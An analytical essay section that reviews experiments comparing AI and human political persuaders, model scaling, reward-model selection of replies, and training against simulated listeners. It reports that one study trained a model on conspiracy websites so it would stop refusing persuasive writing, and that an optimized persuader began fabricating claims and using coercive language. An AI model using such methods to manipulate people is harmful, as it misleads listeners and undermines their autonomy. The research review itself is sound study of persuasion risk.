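| 4. Hypnotic | Have a much stronger effect than any human, either by tailoring a great leader's appeal to each of many people or by getting individuals to do things they would never normally do |
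| 5. Complete control | Make people do anything their bodies are capable of |

Some humans seem to have reached level 3, so the dispute is mainly about level 4. Even the level 3 examples may involve less skill than they appear to. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian emperor and his wife, but they desperately wanted to believe that he could heal their son, and people he had not won over murdered him. Steve Jobs was famously persuasive, but his persuasion had large effects only in selling computers and phones.

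Hypnosis suggests a limit within level 4, because hypnotists need suggestible people who are willing to go along with them, and they generally can't get anyone to do serious harm. Similarly, it is almost impossible to sell a car to someone who doesn't want one. If persuasion generally works like this, greater skill would mostly help with people who need little persuading.

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe couldn't come up with ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. Most people would agree, but he is describing something close to level 5 and restricting it to an extremely short message. A superhuman chess program would also lose if it had only half its pieces. His objection has little bearing on the first kind of level 4 persuader, who could have an enormous effect by influencing many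 people moderately, without being able to make any one of them do something so extreme.

### Forecasting as a test case

*AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already falsifying the prediction about persuasion. It cites a 2025 controlled study in which GPT-4, when it could personalize its arguments, was more persuasive than its human opponents in most debates, as well as suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. But the debates did not require anyone to act against their own interests, and the suicides don't show how chatbots compare with trained human persuaders.

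Narayanan and Kapoor's companion prediction, about forecasting, has held up so far, but only just. In mid-2026 the best AI forecasters and the best humans were too close to tell apart, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Alexander, who writes that blog, says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He proposes using it as a test. If AI levels off near the best humans at forecasting, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion too. If AI keeps improving at forecasting, it might also keep improving at other skills.

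AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* disputes that inference. It predicts that AI will become slightly better than humans at forecasting but not much better, because most events people want to predict are chaotic. For example, a game between two top sports teams is close to a coin flip, and even a superintelligence could do little to improve the prediction. But a small advantage in forecasting would be no more informative about other skills than AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. The newsletter tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful test of whether humans are near the ceiling, but calls claims that AI has already passed it unconvincing.

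## How far the best persuaders exceed ordinary ones

A chess grandmaster beats an untrained adult almost every time. If skill matters as much in persuasion, trained persuaders should do far better than untrained ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 by giving the same task to five groups of human persuaders and to six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

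### The people and the task

The researchers recruited the listeners through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Each listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals before and after a typed conversation. The website randomly assigned each listener a partner, which was an AI system, a human persuader or, for the control group, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. Conversations ran for up to ten turns and lasted a median of 14 minutes.

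The least expert persuaders in Study 1 were 132 ordinary Prolific workers, who earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth. To find talented amateurs, the researchers also held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 other workers competed over four rounds, and 87 of the best joined the experiment. The third group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, choosing those they expected to argue best, and then spent about eight paid hours researching them.

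Study 3 added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour and knew the issues a week in advance. In every group except the random laypeople, the best four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's.

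| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours' research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
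| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same 56 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI, Studies 1 and 2 | | Instructions to rely on information | 13.9 |

Selection and training clearly helped, since the debaters' effect was nearly twice that of random laypeople. But the intervals for the canvassers, the selected laypeople and the debaters overlap so much that the order of these three groups is uncertain. The groups also differed in pay, notice and practice, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of skill. The canvassers had by far the most experience and the highest hourly pay, yet they did no better than the selected laypeople. Perhaps skill at asking for donations transfers only partly to typed arguments about policy.

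The AI systems beat the humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The website's design may have contributed to this. It blocked copying and pasting to keep humans from using AI text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who could paste from a file of prepared answers would work faster. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that all the persuaders were strangers to their listeners.

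### Two figures for the same gap

Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI led the uncoached debaters by 4.6 percentage points in one comparison and 6.0 in another. The two comparisons use the same debater conversations but different sets of AI conversations.

For the smaller figure, the statistical model combines the AI conversations from Studies 1, 2 and 3 into a single estimate of 12.9 points, which is the debaters' 8.3 plus the AI's lead of 4.6. For the larger figure, the model leaves out Study 3, estimates the AI's effect in each remaining study separately, and compares the debaters only with the AI in Study 1. The 13.9 in the table is the average of the AI's effects in Studies 1 and 2. It is higher than 12.9 apparently because the AI systems did less well in Study 3.

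The 4.6-point figure is convenient for comparing all the human groups with the same AI estimate. The 6.0-point figure is a fairer measure of how the debaters did against the AI, because Study 1 randomly assigned listeners to talk to one or the other. It is also the right baseline for judging the coaching, because the 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters also comes from a comparison within one study. Comparing 4.1 with 4.6 would make the coaching look almost useless.

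### Differences between individuals

Within each group, individual persuaders differed little. The standard deviation between them was about 0.7 percentage points when the researchers pooled the groups. For the uncoached debaters alone, the estimate was zero, meaning their results varied no more than chance would explain. With fewer than twenty conversations per debater, small real differences could easily have gone undetected. The best individual estimate in Studies 1 and 2 was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, barely above that group's average of 9.7.

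Such a small spread makes the tournament's success a little puzzling. If laypeople's true abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best tenth average 1.2 points (1.75 standard deviations) above the mean. A tournament would pick them out imperfectly, so the real gain from selection should be even smaller. Yet the selected laypeople did 2.5 points better than the random ones. They also earned twice the hourly wage, competed for much larger prizes and had three hours of practice, any of which might explain the rest of the difference. Alternatively, ordinary people may differ more than the pooled figure suggests, or chance may have widened the difference.

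In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### What earlier research found about expertise

Several earlier studies also suggest that expertise in persuasion helps less than one might expect. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). Both groups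 did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the effects, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Even highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better.

Expertise sometimes helps people predict how persuasive a message will be. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics, behavioural-science practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the effects. Broockman and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it covers 172 messages on 21 issues, rather than seven on one.

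Choosing a message is only part of persuasion, and a practitioner who can't pick the best of several leaflets may still be good at answering a voter's objections. But the result matters for the argument about search, because the gain from choosing among drafts depends on *r*, the correlation between predicted and true effects. Human experts' *r* seems to be close to zero, so they would gain almost nothing from writing a hundred drafts and sending their favourite.

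Some messages still persuade better than others. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a large archive of experiments that American campaigns had run on their own advertisements. Common theories of persuasive advertising had limited power to predict which advertisements worked, and that power depended on the context, but campaigns could identify more persuasive advertisements by testing them. Experts therefore fail to recognise some better messages, and a persuader that predicted listeners' reactions more accurately could find them.

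Language models were already competitive with professional writers before the 2026 experiments. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 write messages on divisive American issues in the voice of a political party. In a test with 4,955 people, these messages were about as persuasive as those written by human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. People have time to draft and revise a single written message, unlike their replies in a live conversation.

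Human persuaders may also do poorly in studies because they are volunteers with no money at stake and don't try very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid persuaders when they succeeded and listeners when they answered correctly. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and this partner argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong.

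People followed Claude's suggestion 67.5% of the time and a paid human's 59.9% of the time. The right baseline is 50%, because someone who ignored their partner would still agree with them on about half the questions. Claude therefore raised compliance by about 17.5 points and the humans by about 10. Claude's lead was larger when arguing for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%), where there was little room to improve.

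These persuaders were motivated amateurs, so the result shows only that paying ordinary people did not close the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters had training, preparation and larger rewards, but still lost.

### Coaching the debaters

The debaters in Study 1 had never received feedback on how persuasive they were. They learned from five practice conversations how the website worked and how its users talked, but not whether they had changed anyone's mind. People usually improve at a skill when they can see their results, so Hackenburg and colleagues built a coaching tool and invited the debaters back for Study 2.

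The 43 who returned could use the tool to argue with the AI that had beaten them and to read its instructions. It also showed them transcripts of their own conversations, each marked with how much the listener's position had shifted. Debaters could ask to see what the AI would have written at any point in a transcript. They used the tool in two four-hour sessions, which the researchers monitored through a group chat. They then argued for the same proposals again under the same rules, and earned an average of £267 each in bonuses.

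The debaters wrote messages that were about ten words (19%) longer and made about 1.6 (54%) more fact-checkable claims per conversation, going from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The AI made about 37 per conversation.

Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect, or an improvement of nearly a third on their earlier 8.3 points. The AI's lead shrank by more, from 6.0 to 4.1 points, presumably because the AI's own effect was slightly smaller in Study 2. That would account for about half of the narrowing.

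The feedback was also less useful than it sounds. Suppose that listeners who start with the same opinion end up with ratings that vary by a standard deviation of 20 points. That is an assumption, though Liu and colleagues found a spread of about 20 points between people in their measure of compliance. A debater who compared ten conversations in one style with ten in another would then see a difference with a standard error of

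20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 9 points

A style that really added two points would often look worse than the alternative. The debaters could see what the AI would have said, but they could hardly learn from their own transcripts which of its habits were worth copying.

### How Go players learned from programs

Professional Go players have been able to learn from programs that play better than any human. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after each move than after the program's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and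 strong programs became public in 2017.

The professionals seem to have learned something general about which moves are good. Memorising the programs' moves might explain some of their improvement, but probably not all of it. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too, as did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, even though by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

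*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyses 749,190 moves from major professional Go games between 2015 and 2019. Before the first strong public program, the average move reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. Afterwards this loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Players can't consult a program during a match, so they must have remembered what they learned from it. Players at every level improved, and the gains were larger for young players and for weaker ones.

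AlphaGo may not be the only cause of the change in how people play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depended on one another in professional games since 1980. This interdependence began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its old level. Professionals now play positions nearly as interdependent as those in games between strong programs, but their error rate in balanced games climbs as the fighting accumulates, while the programs' error rate stays low.

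In relative terms, the debaters' results are closer than they first appear to those of Go players, who learned from superhuman programs. Go professionals closed about 30% of the gap per move, while the AI's lead over the debaters fell by 32%, or by about 17% counting only the debaters' own gain. The main difference is that hundreds of thousands of moves are enough to establish an improvement of this size, while about a thousand conversations before the coaching and a thousand after are too few. The Go players also had a program that would judge any move they asked about, and years to practise, compared with the debaters' eight hours.

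A professional player who knows the right move can play it as easily as a program can, but a debater who knows that the AI wins by supplying more information still has to type that information. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Further coaching might well raise the debaters above 9.7 points, but there is little reason to expect it to bring them level with an AI without those limits.

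### The lead as a chess rating

Persuasive effects can be roughly converted into Elo ratings by assuming how much individual listeners vary. The following illustration assumes a standard deviation of 20 points, as before.

Take two listeners with the same initial opinion, one of whom talks to the AI and the other to an elite debater. The AI "wins" if its listener ends up agreeing more. If final ratings follow a bell curve, the difference between the two listeners has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28 points. With an average lead of 4.6 points,

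chance that the AI wins = Φ(4.6 / 28.3) = Φ(0.163) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

400 × log₁₀(0.565 / 0.435) ≈ 45 points

The lead of 6.0 points would give a rating difference of about 59. These differences depend on the assumed standard deviation. For a lead of 4.6 points, a standard deviation of 10 would double the rating difference to about 90, and one of 30 would reduce it to 30.

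| Comparison | Average difference, pp | Single contests won | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters and random laypeople | 3.6 | 55% | 35 |
| AI and elite debaters | 4.6 | 56% | 45 |
| AI and a chat about something else | 12.9 | 68% | 128 |
| Stockfish 18 and Magnus Carlsen | | 99% (expected score) | 808 |

The small difference between the best persuaders and ordinary ones supports the view that persuasion has a low ceiling. World-class debaters who chose their issues and researched them for hours would beat a random layperson with only 55 listeners in 100. The AI would lose about a third of its contests against a partner who never mentioned the issue. What a listener believes after the conversation depends mostly on the listener, and this was true for every persuader in these experiments.

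Those who expect persuasion to keep rewarding skill can reply that campaigns don't care about single listeners. Suppose the AI and the debaters each talk to 1,000 people, and whoever has the higher average wins. The standard deviation of the difference between the averages is now

20 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.9 points

A true lead of 4.6 is about five times as large, so the debaters would come out ahead less than once in a million attempts. The Elo formula would convert that record to a lead of more than 2,700 points. The lower figure is the right one to compare with chess, because chess ratings describe single games, but an election or a fundraising drive resembles the contest over averages.

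They can also point out that the AI was 5.6 points above the average debater, about eight times the 0.7 points by which a typical human persuader differs from their group's average. The narrow range of human results was therefore a poor guide to what was possible, at least for typed conversations with strangers.

The low rating for single listeners also does not rule out a much higher score for a better persuader. The calculation assumes that listeners' ratings vary as much after conversations with the AI as after conversations with the debaters. If a persuader brought every listener to full agreement, their ratings would not vary, and the persuader would win every contest in which the rival's listener had any doubt left.

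## Whether computing power and training compound into persuasive skill

AlphaZero's training compounded because a better network improved the search, and the better search gave the network better examples to learn from. Persuasion would resemble this if larger models, more training and more deliberation over each message kept producing better persuaders. The largest test so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

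Researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Most participants discussed an issue with a model, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly chose the model and its instructions, which might be to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or supply facts.

### Larger models

The researchers measured a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. The largest model, xAI's Grok-3, used about 64,000 times as many as the smallest, although outsiders can only estimate the figures for companies' private models.

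Companies also give their models different post-training, the training that follows the initial training on text. A larger model might persuade better because of its post-training rather than its size. To separate these effects, the researchers gave a range of openly available models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations.

| Models | Change in persuasive effect for ten times the computing power, pp (95% interval) |
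|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) |

Size clearly helps when post-training is the same. Among the developers' own models, the slope could be zero or as large as in the other rows. The result therefore shows that size is a poor guide to which commercial model will be most persuasive, but not that returns to size have stopped.

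The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 8.6 points and the March 2025 version 11.8, although the two are thought to be the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer version led by 3.5 points. It also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1 points), which used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much computing power, respectively. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a gain of 3.5 points would take about 160 times as much.

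Because each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, every further point takes more computing power than the last. Ten more points would take about two million times as much. By the conversion used earlier for single listeners, a tenfold increase adds only about 16 Elo points. However, the gains didn't visibly level off within the range tested. The researchers also fitted a curve that was free to bend, and it predicted the results no better than a straight line.

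### One message or a conversation

An earlier experiment, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a much clearer limit. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans saw either no message or a single message of 150 to 250 words. Language models, 24 in all, wrote 720 of the messages, and human researchers wrote the rest. A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. But a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, did about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models of the time. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

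The best-fitting curve flattened towards the top. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion, and one with 30 trillion would gain about 1.25 points.

The researchers suspect that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they completed the task. They scored each model on whether its messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The leading models already had perfect scores, and the link between size and persuasion weakened once the analysis accounted for these scores. If this explanation is right, size stops helping once a model can reliably write a competent short argument. But the analysis was exploratory, and the experiment could not establish the cause.

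The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A simpler curve fitted to the single-message results gives a gain of 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. That is more than the 1.59 points found in conversations, though the latter figure is for a tenfold increase in computing power. The experiments differ on whether the gains continue among the largest models. A conversation gives a capable model more to do, because it has to answer whatever the listener says. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so.

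In the single-message results, the true effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points after allowing for model size, compared with 1.0 for differences between models. A persuader that could perfectly identify the best of 100 such messages would gain about 2.5 standard deviations, or 8.5 points, over one that picked at random. This is probably an overestimate, because the 720 messages include incoherent ones from very small models. Even so, choosing better messages might help long after larger models had stopped helping.

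### Choosing the best of twelve replies

For the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that makes this kind of choice. It relies on a reward model, a model trained to predict how well a reply will do, and works in four steps:

1. The researchers collect 56,283 conversations in which a model tried to persuade someone, along with each listener's opinion before and after.
2. They train a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict how much the listener's belief will change.
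3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts at least 12 replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment).
4. The reward model scores every draft, and the system sends the one with the highest prediction. It repeats this after the listener answers.

This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for models with their developers' own post-training: roughly zero in one experiment, 0.80 points in the next, and 0.63 when the researchers combined the two experiments. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

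This is the closest thing to a game program's search that researchers have tried on real listeners, but it looks only one move ahead. The reward model scores the conversation as it would stand after each possible reply, much as a chess program evaluates positions. The system never simulates what the listener might say next.

The earlier formula for search, gain = *r* × σ × *e*(*n*), can roughly estimate the effect of writing more drafts. The estimate is rough because the formula describes one choice rather than a whole conversation. For 20 drafts, *e*(*n*) is about 1.87, so the smaller gain of 0.80 points implies that *r* × σ is about 0.43. With 1,000 drafts, *e*(*n*) would be 3.24 and the gain about 1.4 points, so fifty times as many drafts would add only 0.6 points.

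So more of the same search would achieve little. But *r* × σ could be small for two reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models write similar drafts, which would make σ small. The reward model may also be bad at recognising the best draft, which would make *r* small. Either value could be improved. For example, the system compared only drafts written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect that choosing among drafts written under different instructions would work better.

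A low ceiling would produce the same pattern, since weaker models would have more room to improve than stronger ones. However, the researchers also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the combinations of model, training and instructions predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, so it was evidently possible to exceed what the leading models normally achieved.

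The procedure also ran only once, whereas AlphaZero repeated its loop throughout training. An equivalent loop for persuasion would train the model on the replies that the reward model chose, collect new conversations with real listeners, retrain the reward model on them and start again. Showing that the gains from such a loop level off would take several rounds.

### Evidence from newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025, on the topics of the minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. It measured how many more participants took the persuader's side than in a group that received no persuasion, so its figures are not comparable with shifts on a 0–100 scale. On immigration, the models tested in August won over an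 extra 20% of participants, compared with 13.5% for a campaign video. Earlier work in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Both of their experiments included Grok 4, which allows a partial check of this conclusion. On the minimum wage, the other companies' models compared with Grok 4 as follows.

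| Company | August 2025 model and its lead over Grok 4, pp | November 2025 model and its lead over Grok 4, pp |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.4 | Gemini 3: 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: −1.0 | GPT-5: 3.8 |

All three newer models did better against Grok 4 than their predecessors had, as one would expect if persuasiveness is still rising. But each underlying estimate has a standard error of more than one point, so any of the three improvements could be due to chance. The tasks also differed, since in August the models argued only against raising the minimum wage, while in November they argued against whatever the participant believed.

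Gains from one generation of models may not carry over to the next. The most effective instruction in the 2025 experiments was to supply facts. When Chen and colleagues reused it word for word, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. That drop is larger than the gap between the companies with the most and least persuasive models.

The 2026 contest against debaters and canvassers shows no leap in persuasive skill either. Its newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, apparently took part only in the later studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI's effect on political attitudes seems to have been slightly smaller. Differences between the listeners may explain this, so it is weak evidence that progress has stalled.

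Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion training directly in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text, then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. In the final stage, they trained it to favour whichever of two arguments for the same claim had moved readers more. In a test on 835 Americans, imitation training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model, while the final stage added just 0.03.

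This reverses the earlier pattern, in which imitation did little and learning from measured success helped. But the experiment had only about 167 people in each group. The 95% interval around 0.03 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the final stage might have helped nearly as much as imitation did. GPT-4's texts also had no more effect than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with much larger experiments and suggests that this one could easily miss real effects.

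### What it costs to learn whether a change helped

Unlike Stockfish's developers, a persuader's developers need other people's time to test each change. The number of conversations they need for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level, is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of final ratings among listeners who began with the same opinion, and *d* is the true improvement. If *s* is 20 points, as assumed earlier, and *d* is 1 point, *n* is about 6,300, so comparing the old version with the new takes 12,600 conversations. The median conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. At that length, the comparison would take nearly 3,000 hours of listeners' time and cost about £35,000 at £12 an hour.

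Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many conversations. An improvement of 5 points takes about 250 conversations per version to detect, while one of 0.1 points takes 630,000 and would cost about £3.5 million. Chess programs have improved largely by accumulating small gains, but in persuasion, gains this small are very hard to detect.

A rich organisation could still make progress. The $100 million budget that Barnes imagined, enough for 30 million conversations, would pay for about 2,400 tests of one-point improvements. If one idea in fifty worked, the tests would find nearly 40 good ones. Almost 60 useless ideas would also look good by chance, so the developers would have to retest all the ideas that looked good.

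However, training doesn't have to confirm each improvement separately. A reward model can learn from all past conversations, including those from unsuccessful versions, and detect patterns too faint to show in any one comparison. Companies with popular chatbots may also get feedback without paying for it. A service that held a million relevant conversations a day would reach 12,600 in under twenty minutes. But users don't normally rate their beliefs before and after a conversation, so the company would have to rely on behavior it can observe, such as purchases, which are a poor measure of most beliefs.

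### Simulated listeners

A language model that plays the listener can finish a conversation in seconds and report its belief after every message. This makes it practical to train a persuasive model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many conversations and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses 64 simulated conversations for each round of training. If people were the listeners and each conversation took 14 minutes, every round would require about 15 hours of listening.

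Training models to persuade simulated listeners makes them better at persuading simulated listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter persuader trained by talking to one language model improved against that model and two others, so it had learned more than one listener's weaknesses. It still did worse than leading models that had no such training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports larger gains. When another small persuader trained against a stubborn simulated listener, the measured belief shift it produced rose from 0.49 to 0.86.

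But whether such a persuader would do better with people depends on how closely the simulation matches their behavior. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people who reported their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their belief. The rest shifted a lot early on, then drifted partly back. Another language model rated how human the recorded conversations and belief changes looked. Real people scored 80 out of 100, and an ordinary language model playing the listener scored about 65.

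Moore and colleagues then built a listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, each with a probability that rises or falls as arguments come in. It scored 81 for how human it looked to a language model, which is a fairly weak test. More important for training, replacing one simulated listener with the other changed which persuaders did best. A developer who relied on the wrong simulation could therefore use a lot of computing power improving the wrong persuader.

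Another difficulty is that none of the models tested in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) could reproduce participants' initial opinions. When given the real opinions, some models changed them by amounts not detectably different from the human changes, but others still failed. A simulation may therefore need to start from real people's opinions, and even then it might not stay realistic in later rounds.

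Simulated listeners also respond to partly different things than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models with people on an online forum who confirmed which replies had changed their view. The features with the strongest effect were the same for both, but people gave more weight to new content and assertive language, while the models gave more to formatting and to whether a reply stayed close to the topic. The models also put too much weight on credibility and too little on emotion.

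A simulation that looks realistic also doesn't necessarily predict a message's effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares simulations with real experiments and finds that, across countries, the realism of the simulated answers was almost uncorrelated with how accurately they predicted an intervention's effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, reports that models can produce statistically significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people. A model trained to persuade simulated listeners like these would learn many techniques that have no effect on people.

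An imperfect simulation could still be useful if it predicted real effects even slightly better than human experts do. A developer could screen thousands of messages on simulated listeners and test only the best few on people. Reinforcement learning against the simulation is riskier because it trains the persuader to produce whatever the simulation rewards, including messages it wrongly rates as persuasive.

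The persuader that trained on stubborn simulated listeners shows how this might happen. In one set of tests, it made up about one claim per conversation at the start and more than six after 100 rounds of training. Its language also became more coercive, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information on real listeners in 2025, its inaccurate claims increased slightly but it was no more persuasive. The simulated listeners may therefore have rewarded fabrication that would not make the persuader more effective with people.

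## How much a narrow channel limits the persuader

A chess engine that starts with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, however deeply it searches. Searching only helps it choose among the available moves, and it may have no move that is good enough. A persuader that can only type may be limited in the same way. It has a few hundred or a few thousand words, and if no message of that length would change the listener's mind, a more intelligent persuader won't find one.

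The analogy shows that skill can't overcome every handicap, but typing may be a much smaller handicap than losing half the pieces. Nakamura lost to Stockfish 5 even with an extra pawn. How much a persuader loses depends on how much can pass through the channel between persuader and listener.

A narrow channel also limits what the persuader learns about the listener. A chess program sees the whole board, while a persuader in a text conversation sees only what the listener types. A canvasser on a doorstep might also notice a frown, a child's bicycle or a rival party's poster. Such clues may not help much. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the listener's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on demographic and political details as well. This personalization raised the persuasive effect by only 0.43 percentage points on average, so either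 the details matter little or the models used them poorly.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

Elite debaters in Study 1 of the 2026 experiments wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds on each, or 34 words a minute including time for reading and thinking. The AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference in throughput, the number of words delivered in a given time, explained the AI's lead. They added a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

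The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the length they asked for each day, so that the overall average would approach the debaters':

next day's target = (*E* − *p* × *m*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the desired average message length, *p* is the share of planned conversations already collected, and *m* is the average message length so far. If *E* is 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words.

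| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds per reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per conversation (words × turns) | about 1,900 | about 350 | about 280 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | 4 to 5 |
| Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI, pp | | −4.2 | −4.1 |

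The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Listeners stayed for about the same number of turns with both versions of the AI, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish by judging positions better while examining far fewer of them. The AI persuaders instead had the advantage of getting through far more material than the debaters, and there is no sign in this test that they were better at choosing what to say.

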